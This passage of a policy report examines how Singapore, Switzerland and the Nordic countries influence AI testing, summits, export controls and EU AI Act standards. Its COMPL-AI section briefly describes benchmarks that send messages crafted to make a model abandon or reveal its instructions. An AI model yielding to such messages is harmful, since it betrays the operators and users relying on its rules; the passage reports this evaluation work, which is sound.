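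The meeting also brought offers of funding for some of the research. Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, welcomed them but named no donors or amounts. If the money arrives, the Consensus will have begun to affect what researchers do. Its effect on developers is less clear. The 2026 contributors write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods are not enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them, which a text about research priorities cannot provide.

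### Pax Silica

While Singapore's scientists were seeking ties with both the United States and China, its government joined Pax Silica, a US initiative to secure the supply of minerals, chips, energy and other things that AI needs. According to MDDI (2025), Singapore signed the group's non-binding declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025, along with Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and the United States.

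*The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), published by the Australian Department of Industry, never names China. But it calls for less dependence on unreliable suppliers and for action against overcapacity and dumping, which are standard American complaints about Chinese industry. The signatories also recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their policies on sensitive technologies. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, written for the American arm of an Indian think tank, more directly describes the group's purpose as sustaining American leadership and includes preventing Chinese and Russian dominance among its aims.

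Singapore's ministers avoid this language. In January, MDDI (2026) told parliament that joining the summit fitted Singapore's policy of working with partners for mutual benefit. The same reply shows that the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates also attended the summit but were not among the first signatories. Singapore could likewise have attended without signing and joined a few months later.

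Singapore appears to treat the two powers unevenly. It signed the American declaration on the first day, but nine months later was still considering the Chinese invitation. The comparison is imperfect, because joining an organisation may bring duties that signing a non-binding text does not. The ministry also declined to compare Pax Silica with WAICO, saying that Singapore's overall relationship with each partner matters more than any single initiative.

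So far Singapore has given up little by joining the Pax Silica consortium. The group has grown quickly, and by June 2026 its members included Finland, Norway and Sweden, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Its large and varied membership makes joining less of a declaration of loyalty to the United States. Bean finds that the consortium has produced few tangible results, though there is a proposal for Temasek, a Singaporean state investor, to invest in a Pax Silica fund.

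The group's attitude to regulation also poses little difficulty for Singapore. At the June summit, 35 countries signed a statement supporting a "pro-growth regulatory environment" (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*). Singapore's testing tools are voluntary, and Teo presents safety as a way to encourage businesses to use AI.

Singapore has not gained much protection either. The declaration's signatories promised to try to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. But that June, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its newest models under an order that covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The models were still unavailable when the Pax Silica partners met on 25 June. A State Department representative told The National that protecting critical technologies was compatible with the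 coalition's aims.

### Chip controls and the Megaspeed case

In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened export controls on advanced chips for five countries, including Singapore. Companies there must now apply for American licences, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* (2026). Singapore had signed the Pax Silica declaration eleven months earlier, and was asking Washington how legitimate businesses could keep their access to AI hardware. The rule could also slow testing, because laboratories need many of the same chips to run large models, even those that are free to download.

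The United States is concerned about chips reaching China through other countries. One case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, and the American server maker Supermicro. AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026) gives the government's account. Singapore's police ministry began its own investigation of Megaspeed in February 2025, and learned four months later that the US export-control agency was also interested in the company. To check what the companies had told them, investigators needed records from abroad, so they asked the United States, the other countries where goods had gone, and Supermicro. Supermicro gave them very little help, which they reported to their American counterparts.

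An interviewer asked Teo in November why Washington was not cooperating. She declined to guess and said that law enforcement agencies often have reasons for withholding information. She had met the US deputy secretary of state, and the two sides had agreed to keep talking.

The case shows how little control Singapore has over its own reputation. Washington may doubt whether Singapore can stop chips from leaking to China, but Singapore needs American records to prove a leak. Its government also has to explain itself to China. Teo said that Singapore does not condone firms that use their links with it to break other countries' laws, but she promised to actively investigate only breaches of Singapore's own laws. This distinction lets Singapore act against smuggling without presenting itself as an enforcer of American policy.

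Prime Minister Lawrence Wong made a similar point in Beijing on 21 November. He welcomed genuine Chinese investment but said he was concerned about firms abusing Singapore's trusted position to get round American export controls, according to The Star's *Singapore welcomes genuine Chinese investments, but not abuse of its trusted position* (2026). Giving this warning in Beijing probably reassured Washington more than another speech in Singapore would have. Wong also made clear to Chinese firms that Singapore's openness to them has limits set partly by American law.

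### How neutral Singapore is

Supporters of Singapore's approach can point out that American and Chinese researchers attended both scientific exchanges, that large Chinese companies joined the second, and that both countries sent experts to the ISO meeting in April. Pong reports in an RSIS commentary that Singapore has earned the nickname "Digital Switzerland". Tan compares Singapore's role in AI with its role in finance, where it became a centre without a large home market because firms from many countries trusted it as a place to do business.

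A more sceptical reading is that Singapore speaks evenly about both powers but gives way when Washington insists, because it depends on the United States. It needs American chips and models, and about 6,000 American companies operate there. Pong quotes a regional AI developer who asked in 2025, "What if the Western powers decide to turn their models off?" The United States did so a year later, for 19 days, without exempting Singapore. In her May speech, before the withdrawal, Teo named over-dependence on a few companies and countries as one of her main worries about AI.

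The sceptics are right that Singapore has little to bargain with on hardware and access to models, but its neutrality is more than a matter of tone. It can host a scientific meeting while relying on American suppliers, but Chinese participants need to believe that they can speak freely and that the final text will reflect their comments. More Chinese participants came to the second meeting than to the first.

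Brokering between governments requires more than this. The United States had worked with Singapore on testing well before the exchanges, and MDDI's *US Singapore Shared Principles and Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence* records plans for joint work between the two countries' safety institutes. But no US federal agency is listed as a contributor to either edition of the Consensus. Without American officials taking part, Singapore has a channel between scientists and companies that governments may listen to, but not yet one that they use themselves. Certifying American or Chinese conduct would be harder, because the country being judged could retaliate. China would also have reason to doubt a finding in America's favour from a state whose chip supply depends on American licences.

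Singapore may find it harder to put off choices in 2027. It will chair ASEAN that year and plans to push for closer integration, according to CNA's *Singapore to push for deeper ASEAN integration, wider partnerships* (2026). ASEAN has no position on either Pax Silica or WAICO. If other members ask for one, Singapore will have to lead the discussion having signed the American declaration and perhaps not yet answered the Chinese invitation.

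## Switzerland as host and test developer

Switzerland has a much longer record of hosting rival powers than Singapore, which is nicknamed "Digital Switzerland" after it. Geneva hosted the first United Nations dialogue on AI governance in July 2026 and will host the next global AI summit in June 2027. Switzerland also does technical work, which is less noticed abroad. Researchers in Zurich helped write one of the first test suites for the EU's AI Act, and Swiss public institutions have trained a large language model that anyone can inspect.

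### The UN dialogue in Geneva

The UN General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The first session, on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 3,000 people, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

Switzerland hosted the meeting but had little control over it. The General Assembly had set the topics in its resolution, and its president chose the co-chairs. They came from El Salvador and Estonia, so a small state can evidently help run such a meeting without hosting it. The next session will be in New York in May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea (United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*).

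One of the four themes was safe AI and the compatibility of national approaches. According to a United Nations transcript, Costa Rica proposed that governments agree on shared terms, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and multilingual evaluation methods before the 2027 session. They would also start working towards recognising one another's tests, audits and certificates.

The co-chairs' summary is much more general. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the summary's four areas of convergence, which do not include testing: AI's promise and side effects, the gaps between rich and poor countries, human rights and child protection, and the need for cooperation. This fits the priorities governments had stated beforehand. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments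 ranked capacity-building first in the consultations, while most other groups ranked safety first. The United States took part only at working level, and the dialogue has a mandate for just one more session.

### What a summit host can decide

The 2027 summit belongs to a separate series, which began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. No treaty or UN resolution governs the series, so the host has far more freedom.

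Even the choice of host is informal. UVEK's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), a set of internal government papers, shows that each host has a say in choosing the next. Swiss officials had therefore been courting India since December 2024. They helped to chair working groups for the New Delhi summit and set aside 130,000 francs for the bid, including a stand and an event there. Other countries also wanted to host the 2027 summit.

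The Swiss government, the Federal Council, set the agenda for the Geneva AI Summit 2027 on 12 August 2026. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity for all and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The government also appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, as its delegate to shape the summit's direction, bring in senior participants and prompt initiatives (Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026)). Her experience is relevant because CERN has kept scientists from rival states working together for decades. The main event will take place at the Palexpo exhibition centre on 21 and 22 June 2027, after preparatory events open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society (BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026)).

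The host also decides who attends the main event, which is by invitation only. UVEK, the ministry in charge, and the foreign ministry proposed inviting ministers rather than heads of government, because hosting leaders would have added several million francs in security and protocol costs. They acknowledged that the leaders' summits at Bletchley and Paris had attracted far more attention than the ministers' meeting in Seoul. Ministers also usually have less authority than presidents to make commitments on the spot.

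The government now puts the summit's cost at about 6 million francs. Britain spent about 43 million on Bletchley and France at least 11 million on Paris, by UVEK's figures. The responsible minister, Albert Rösti, expects the summit to succeed despite its rather small budget, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026).

A host's influence over the text depends mostly on the preparation. Switzerland plans for working groups to negotiate declarations or agreements before the ministers arrive. The draft budget of December 2025 allowed 85,000 francs for the meetings of about five groups, compared with 305,000 for branding and 375,000 for lunches and coffee breaks. Officials' salaries come out of other budgets, so the comparison understates the resources going into the negotiations. But 85,000 francs pays for some online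 sessions and one meeting in Geneva per group, which is very little time to agree on a testing method. The joint tests that Singapore led took months each, even though the institutes involved already knew one another.

Sponsors pay part of the summit's cost. The Swiss Federal Council has promised that their money will not influence the summit's direction, official agenda or political outcomes. Under the sponsorship terms in UVEK's papers, however, a company that pays 250,000 francs or more gets a speaker on a panel in the official programme. A developer could therefore pay to take part in a discussion of its own models, although this is not the same as influencing the final text.

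### What Geneva has been asked to deliver

In April 2026, the Swiss organisations GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace summarised a 42-person roundtable and 55 written submissions for the officials planning the summit. Their report, *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026), describes frustration with summits that produce only principles. Contributors asked for audit templates, benchmarks, red teaming protocols and a common format for incident reports. Some wanted a Swiss certificate or trust label for AI.

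One submission came closer to verification in the arms-control sense by proposing that Switzerland offer "remote attestation", in which a chip produces a cryptographic statement of what software it is running, so that someone elsewhere can check it. The proposal counted on others trusting the service because Switzerland is neutral. Several contributors also wanted the government to set up a follow-up mechanism before the summit, so that somebody would still be responsible for the results a year later.

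The sample was small and far from representative, and included staff of Nvidia, Amazon's cloud division, IBM and SAP. Such companies stand to gain from voluntary toolkits, which may help explain why the report does not recommend "a universal treaty process".

In October, members of every parliamentary group in the National Council, Switzerland's lower house, called for the summit to focus on global AI risks (Schurter (2026), in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*). One of them, the Green politician Gerhard Andrey, asks for an international agreement on extreme risks and for standards and testing capacity, because developers still largely test their own models. Andrey (2026), in *Parldigi direkt*, suggests that the National Test Institute for Cybersecurity could become an independent AI tester whose findings are accepted abroad, as the Spiez Laboratory's are for chemical and biological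 agents.

The government has committed to much less. In August it promised to seek partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches that outlast the summit, but it didn't mention a testing method, a testing body or verification. Rösti wants the framework for international AI rules to be as lean as possible, according to *Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung* (2026). In November the government opposed a motion for international rules on severe AI risks, though it partly shared the motion's aim (Inside IT, *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab*, 2026). But Andrey writes that the government now recommends accepting a cross-party motion that asks for a more ambitious summit and the money for it. A motion binds the Swiss government only if both chambers pass it.

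### COMPL-AI: from a law to a score

Swiss researchers have already begun work on testing ahead of the summit. The EU's AI Act describes the qualities an AI system should have but gives no way to measure them. Article 15, for instance, requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their behaviour. A developer could reasonably ask how much resistance is enough and against which attacks.

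ETH Zurich, INSAIT (a research institute in Bulgaria) and LatticeFlow AI (an ETH spin-off that sells AI testing) developed COMPL-AI, released in October 2024, to try to make such provisions testable. In *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), Philipp Guldimann, Alexander Spiridonov and colleagues sorted the Act's provisions under six principles, derived 18 technical requirements from them, and matched these to 27 benchmarks. Each benchmark gives a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

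For Article 15, one of the requirements is resilience to cyberattacks. The matching benchmarks give a model a rule to follow or a secret to keep, then send it messages written to make it break the rule or give the secret away. Other provisions go through the same steps:

| Principle | Technical requirement | What the test does |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | Resilience to cyberattacks | Tries to make the model drop or reveal its instructions |
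| Privacy and data governance | No copyright infringement | Gives the opening of a book and checks whether the model recites the rest |
| Transparency | Disclosure of AI | Asks the model whether it is human |
| Fairness | No discrimination | Changes a person's sex or race and checks whether the model's prediction changes |

The team first tested 12 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. None fully met the requirements, and the main weaknesses were in robustness, safety, diversity and fairness. Reuters reported that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had the highest average score, 0.89, and that on discriminatory output, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.46 and Alibaba's Qwen1.5 72B Chat 0.37. The researchers also found fault with the benchmarks and had no adequate test for some requirements, such as explainability.

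A score of 0.46 does not mean that a model breaks the law. The Act contains no such scale, and another team could have picked different benchmarks for the same article. Many of the provisions also apply to high-risk systems, which are finished products, while COMPL-AI tests the underlying model. A hospital's chatbot could fail Article 15 because of a badly designed filter even if its model scored well.

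A European Commission spokesperson welcomed COMPL-AI as a first step in turning the EU AI Act into technical requirements. This gave COMPL-AI's scores no legal weight, but it was notable because the work was led from Switzerland, which had no vote on the Act. COMPL-AI is more useful to an engineer than the AI Verify crosswalks because it provides a test that someone can run and dispute.

In early 2025, LatticeFlow ran the COMPL-AI test suite on smaller models derived from the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 and reported that they had weak resistance to hijacked instructions. The suite's developers later rebuilt it on Inspect, the British testing tool, which makes it easier for people who already use Inspect to add the COMPL-AI tests to their own. There is still no public evidence that a model developer has changed a model because of a COMPL-AI score.

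### What Apertus offers testers

In September 2025, ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They also published the training code, the means to reconstruct the training data, and copies of the model saved at intervals during training. Most "open" models, such as Meta's Llama, come only as trained parameters, so testers can run them and study their internals but cannot see what data they were trained on.

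This lets testers answer questions that they can only guess at with other models. If Apertus does well on a benchmark, a researcher can search the training data for the benchmark's questions to find out whether the model had already seen the answers. If it gives harmful advice in one language, a researcher can check saved copies of the model to find when the behaviour appeared and what text it was learning from at the time. The training data covers more than 1,000 languages, so Apertus is well suited to the multilingual work that Singapore's joint tests began. A government also cannot make the model unavailable in the middle of a test, as happened with Anthropic's models in June 2026.

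Apertus is much less useful for studying frontier risks because it is far less capable than the best American and Chinese models. Testing it cannot show how those models might respond to a request for help with a cyberattack. It is more useful for checking the tests themselves. If a method misses a known fault in Apertus, where researchers can look up the right answer, it deserves little trust on a closed model.

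Contributors to the April consultation repeatedly named Apertus as a flagship Swiss contribution to the summit. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace also report that some respondents said Switzerland lacks computing capacity certified for private or regulated data. A hospital might therefore struggle to find somewhere to test Apertus on patient records.

### The convention and the Swiss bill

Swiss law on AI is still at an early stage. In February 2025 the government decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI rather than copy the EU's AI Act. It plans to change Swiss law where the convention requires it and otherwise regulate sector by sector. The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, is a human rights organisation with 46 member states. Switzerland signed the convention in March 2025.

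The government planned to publish a draft law for consultation by the end of 2026, so that cantons, parties and associations could comment before a bill went to parliament. The consultation had not begun in early October, when 30 members of parliament formed a group on AI (Inside IT's *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich* (2026)). After the consultation, parliament must debate the bill, and opponents can force a referendum, so any new testing duty is probably years away.

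The convention requires its parties to have AI systems assessed for risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to require testing before first use "where appropriate". Its full obligations apply to public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each country may apply the same obligations or take other measures. Countries can exempt systems that protect national security, and the convention does not cover national defence. A company training a frontier model for commercial sale may therefore face few new duties, depending on which option a country chooses.

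To help countries carry out the assessments, the Council of Europe committee that negotiated the convention adopted a four-part method called HUDERIA in November 2024. If a Swiss canton wanted software to decide which unemployed people get extra help, officials would first examine the context, including who might be harmed and whether the software is suitable at all. Next, they would consult those affected, such as jobseekers and caseworkers. They would then judge each possible harm by how serious, reversible and likely it is, and how many people it would affect. Last, they would write a plan to prevent or repair the harms, and revisit the assessment when the software or its use changes.

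HUDERIA is voluntary and does not specify which test to run or what score to require. Its strength is in identifying the risks of using a system in a particular setting, whereas COMPL-AI measures a model independently of where it will be used. The canton could use HUDERIA to discover that wrongly refusing help to older workers is its most serious risk, then design an application test for that risk.

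The convention is also the clearest case of Swiss influence on an AI text. Thomas Schneider, a Swiss ambassador, skilfully chaired the committee that negotiated it, and he has since helped to run the consultations for the summit. The United States, the EU, Britain, Israel, Norway and Iceland signed in September 2024, but China took no part. To finish the treaty, the negotiators had to accommodate American objections to binding rules on private companies, so it only weakly constrains the companies that build frontier models.

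### Why a Swiss certificate may stop at the border

Ratifying the convention will not help a Swiss company show that its product meets the EU's AI Act. For some high-risk products, the Act requires conformity assessment by a "notified body", an outside assessor that an EU country has approved. A body outside the EU can do this work only if the EU has an agreement with its country.

Switzerland has had a mutual recognition agreement with the EU since 2002. It covers 20 groups of products, such as machinery and medical devices, but recognition in each group lasts only while both sides keep the relevant chapter up to date. The EU stopped updating the medical devices chapter in May 2021, after talks on a wider treaty with Switzerland collapsed. Swiss manufacturers then had to appoint a representative inside the EU and get their certificates from an assessor there, even though their products were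 no less safe than before.

The AI Act raises the same difficulty. A Swiss maker of software that finds tumours in X-rays would need an assessor that the EU recognises for both medical devices and the Act's requirements. A Swiss laboratory could run every test correctly and still be unable to issue the certificate. The worldwide accreditation arrangements do not solve this, because they establish a laboratory's competence but do not make its findings legally valid in other countries.

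Swiss companies can work around the problem by running notified bodies in the EU. SGS, a large testing company, has them in Belgium and Finland. The company keeps its customers, but the legal authority and some of the skilled work move to the EU.

In December 2024, Swiss and EU negotiators agreed on a package of treaties that would commit both sides to keeping the recognition agreement up to date. The package needs approval from the Swiss parliament and very probably from voters. Even then, the two sides would have to agree that Swiss rules on AI are equivalent to the EU's, which will be harder to show if Switzerland regulates sector by sector. The EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk obligations by 16 months, which leaves some time.

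### Whether neutral ground matters

The first argument for Geneva as a host is that rivals attend events there. Tanner and colleagues note that in July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology chose a Geneva summit of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, to launch an initiative for pooling tests of large models. American executives attended events the same week. A launch in Shanghai would have made the initiative look more like a Chinese project. Switzerland's foreign and communications ministries make a similar argument in their papers, adding that Geneva already has the diplomats, standards bodies and conference halls.

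Some of those consulted in April doubted that neutrality was enough. They preferred to rely on "structural credibility", meaning the trust that Swiss institutions such as the financial regulator have earned through their work. The distinction between neutrality and earned trust has some basis, because American and German intelligence secretly owned the Swiss cipher-machine maker Crypto AG. Another contributor argued that neutral hosting is credible only if Switzerland actively engages China.

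The ministries' papers also show that the summit is partly meant to protect Geneva as a place of business. They describe efforts to move UN work on digital policy from Geneva to New York, competition from Gulf cities and cuts caused by American policy. The summit can still be useful, but a government that mainly wants a successful event has reason to avoid the disputes most likely to spoil it.

Great powers rarely accept a proposal because of where they discussed it. The United States refused to sign the Paris declaration in 2025 although France had spent heavily and invited heads of government. Andrey hopes Geneva can do for AI what Basel does for banking as home to the international committee that sets capital rules. But those rules took shape after American and British regulators reached their own agreement in 1987 and pressed the others to follow. Basel was a good place to finish a deal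 that two financial powers already wanted. Participants in the forum that Tanner and colleagues describe doubted that the UN would achieve much on AI unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems.

Hosts have had more success with companies. At the Seoul summit in 2024, which South Korea held jointly with Britain, 16 AI companies promised to publish frameworks describing which risks they would consider intolerable and how they would test for them. The companies included the leading American developers and one from China, Zhipu AI. Several companies without a framework published one before the Paris summit nine months later. The promises were voluntary and the frameworks vary in quality, but outsiders can now check a developer's conduct against its published framework.

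In Geneva, companies and willing governments could agree to report test results in a common format, including the number of prompts, the access testers had and the faults they found, without waiting for a treaty between the United States and China. Costa Rica has already proposed much of the groundwork. Switzerland would have to settle on such a goal early, because the working groups have only until June 2027 and each has funding for only one in-person meeting.

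## Nordic roles in European AI standards and certification

The Nordic countries work within the EU's system, whereas Switzerland needs the EU's agreement before its certificates count there. Danish Standards, the national standards body, runs the secretariat of the committee that writes technical standards for the EU's AI Act. Norwegian experts help draft the standards, and DNV, a Norwegian certification company, has its own method for checking AI systems. EU rules reach any developer that wants to sell in the EU, including American and Chinese ones, which a Danish or Norwegian law could hardly do. It is much less clear how far these rules reflect what the Nordic countries wanted.

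### How a standard becomes a route to compliance

The AI Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use, so a Danish company that sells software for ranking job applicants must control the software's risks, train it on suitable data, let people oversee it, and make it accurate and secure. The company also needs a quality management system, with written procedures for designing and testing the software and for dealing with faults.

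The Act leaves the detail of these duties to harmonised standards. The Commission asks private standards bodies to write them, reviews the result, and lists the standards it approves in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a listed standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume that it meets the matching legal requirement unless they find evidence that it doesn't. The company may use another method, but then has to show that the method is good enough.

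Before selling the software, the company must complete a conformity assessment. For recruitment tools, it does this itself, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. Many medical devices need assessment by an outside notified body. A developer of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may assess its own system, with no outside check before sale, if it has fully applied the listed standards. Otherwise, it needs a notified body.

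Following a standard does not guarantee a good product. Euronews reported that Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the drafting committee, said an AI system could carry the CE mark and still be biased, because standards bodies tend to focus more on process than on outcomes.

Following an existing international standard doesn't automatically give a supplier a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. The European Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that several certifiers already use, unsuitable for the Act's requirement on quality management. It found that the two texts define "risk" differently and give management systems different purposes. An ISO 42001 certificate therefore doesn't provide that presumption, and Singapore's proposed ISO standard on testing generative AI would have to pass the same review to provide it.

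### One standard listed, the rest late

The committee has fallen far behind. European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives most of these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for high-risk systems |
| April 2025 | The committee misses its first deadline |
| August 2025 | It misses an extended deadline |
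| July 2026 | The EU postpones the high-risk rules, partly because the standards are missing |
| October 2026 | The Commission lists the first standard |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules begin for listed uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules begin for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The EU postponed the Act's requirements by 16 months for recruitment software and by a year for medical devices. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU has only gained time and that the changes are more cosmetic than real. That criticism is fair if, as Raposo believes, the Act demands too much. But the delay did solve a real problem, because companies due to comply in August 2026 would have had no listed standards to follow.

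The first standard, EN 18286, covers the quality management system. It gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The Danish company can now rely on this standard for its procedures, but no listed standard covers its data, accuracy or defences against attack. The COMPL-AI test suite covers some of these areas but has no legal standing.

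### What the Danish secretariat controls

The drafting committee, JTC 21, belongs to two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards bodies of EU countries and some neighbours. CEN-CENELEC's *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022) names Danish Standards as the committee's secretariat.

A secretariat schedules meetings, circulates drafts, collects comments and records decisions, which gives it some control over the pace of the work. It can also help a small delegation by sending papers early enough for two or three people to read them. But it is supposed to be neutral, and a Danish official who used the post to push Danish wording would soon lose the other members' trust. Danish Standards' *Your work on the committee* describes the organisation as facilitating the work of its national committees, while the users write the standards.

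Others hold the posts with more direct influence over the text of the standards. In 2024, JTC 21 had a German chair and a French vice-chair (Hilding and Fischer, 2024, *European AI standardization and the AI Act*). Working groups draft the standards. Small Business Standards, an association representing small companies, leads the group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, so it probably has more say over those drafts than Denmark does.

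National bodies then comment and vote. Unlike in ISO, larger countries' votes count for more. The Commission makes the final decision on legal effect. Seven of its officials are registered as observers in the committee. In February 2025 it reviewed every draft and found problems with their scope, level of detail and fit with one another.

*Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes procedural changes that the two bodies made in October 2025 to save time. A small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. A draft that did well in the public consultation could skip the formal vote, and any comments would wait for the next edition. This makes it harder for a small country to correct a text late in the process. A Finnish expert who spots a bad requirement during the consultation may see it published anyway,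 and companies will build their compliance systems around that first edition.

### Who sends the experts

Large companies can pay several specialists to attend standards meetings for years. They can also take part through the national body of any country where they have a suitable office, so an expert in a Nordic delegation may work for an American firm.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, found that 56% of the AI experts in France's national standards body represented corporate interests, as did 50% in Britain's and 58% in the Netherlands'. The Commission cites JTC 21's own questionnaire, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

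The two counts cover different groups, so both may be right. How the independents are classified matters a lot, because a consultant may have a technology company as a client, which is why Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to disclose their clients. Outsiders cannot check the experts' affiliations, because CEN and CENELEC don't publish the membership list or the minutes, and even the committee's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. In its reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said it held no official statistics. It also defended industry's central role, saying that the work needs technical experts and that companies are the main users of standards.

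The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026, finding no maladministration but encouraging the Commission to press standards bodies for more openness (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). As the secretariat, Danish Standards would be well placed to help, but CEN and CENELEC would first need to change their confidentiality rules.

### DNV's method from ships and energy

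DNV started in 1864 by assessing ships for insurers, and now also certifies wind farms, pipelines and medical devices. Its *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (DNV-RP-0671, 2023) appeared about ten months before the final AI Act. One company can write guidance faster than a committee of national bodies. But the guide is a "recommended practice", not a listed standard, so following it creates no presumption of conformity with the Act.

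DNV's usual certificates last three to five years. That period suits steel, which corrodes slowly, but DNV (2023) concluded that new data could invalidate an AI system's certificate at any time. Its guide therefore calls for continuous assurance, or at least a new assessment each time the system changes.

In *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI*, the DNV researcher Hafver (2025) explains that the method starts from a claim and builds an argument for it. For example, if software predicts when a pump on an oil platform will fail, the main claim might be that it warns the crew at least two days ahead. This depends on smaller claims, namely that the sensors measure vibration accurately, the model recognises the signs of wear, and the crew acts on the alarm. Each needs evidence, such as calibration records, tests on past failures and drills. The argument also lists its assumptions,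 for instance that the pump runs at normal pressure.

Different companies are responsible for different claims, so each prepares its own part, which DNV calls an assurance module. "Assurance contracts" keep the modules consistent. For example, if the model works only when sensor error stays below 2%, the sensor supplier has to guarantee that limit. When the developer retrains the model, it can update its own evidence and check whether the other modules are still valid, without starting again.

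This goes further than AI Verify's questionnaire because a reader can follow the reasoning from the calibration record to the claim about the pump and see which step is weakest. But it takes far more work, and someone still has to judge whether the evidence is enough. DNV sells assurance, so it gains business if customers come to expect the kind of argument its guide describes.

There is little public evidence about who uses the guide. DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, a British government collection, includes it but states that inclusion is not an endorsement. In March 2026 DNV said it was already working with companies on AI, without naming any. DNV is also leading a Norwegian consortium that plans to try out industrial AI under supervision and work out what evidence of safety it needs. The initiative grew out of a declaration by Norway's main employers' organisation. Equinor,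 Telenor and Yara signed the declaration, but that doesn't show that they use the guide.

DNV's expertise has reached at least one regulator. Havtil, Norway's offshore safety authority, has on its website a DNV report on AI in the petroleum industry, *State of the art for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024). Havtil already supervises the platforms where such software would run, so it could ask operators for this kind of evidence regardless of what happens in JTC 21.

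### The Norwegian sandbox

Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, influences others through a regulatory sandbox it has run since 2021. Its lawyers and technical staff spend several months with an organisation developing an AI system. Participants get advice, but no exemption from the law or seal of approval. At the end, Datatilsynet publishes a report explaining how it interprets the law.

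NAV, the national welfare agency, was one of the first participants. When someone is on long-term sick leave, NAV must usually hold a meeting with the person and the employer within 26 weeks. A caseworker decides some weeks earlier whether the meeting is needed, and has to guess whether the person will still be away. NAV thought it was holding too many unnecessary meetings and wanted a model to predict how long each absence would last.

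Datatilsynet and NAV concluded that NAV had a legal basis for using the model's prediction to support a caseworker's decision. They were less sure that NAV could train the model on the records of large numbers of past claimants, because the welfare laws allowed NAV to process personal data to handle cases but did not clearly mention developing algorithms. They also found that checking whether the model treated some groups worse could be difficult, because NAV might need sensitive information about those groups that the model itself didn't use.

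Welfare agencies in Sweden or Portugal face the same questions. Norway applies the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, through the European Economic Area, so the reasoning is useful to them too. The answer about training would still depend on each country's welfare law.

Other regulators have set up similar schemes. Sweden's data protection authority ran a pilot with hospitals that wanted to train a model together without pooling patient records, and Denmark opened an AI sandbox in 2024. Both may have learned from Norway, though Norway had itself borrowed the idea from the British data protection regulator. There is less evidence that Norwegian reports have changed foreign regulators' decisions.

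Norway also cannot take much credit for the sandboxes in the AI Act, because the Commission had already included them in its proposal of April 2021, when Norway's had barely begun. EU countries should each have at least one running by August 2027. These will have more regulatory effect than Norway's, because authorities must take a participant's final report into account when they assess whether its product complies.

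### A vote on the standard but not on the law

The Nordic countries have different rights over the law but similar ones over the standards.

| | Denmark, Sweden, Finland | Norway, Iceland |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on EU laws | Yes | No |
| Vote on European standards | Yes | Yes |
| When an EU regulation applies | Directly, on the date it sets | After it enters the European Economic Area agreement and national law |

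A Council of the European Union (2026) document lists Denmark, Sweden and Finland among the 21 member states that sent comments and drafting suggestions when the EU was revising the AI Act in early 2026. Norway and Iceland could only offer advice. The resulting law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), is labelled "Text with EEA relevance", but it cannot take effect in Norway or Iceland until a joint committee adds it to the EEA Agreement. By then there is little chance of changing the text.

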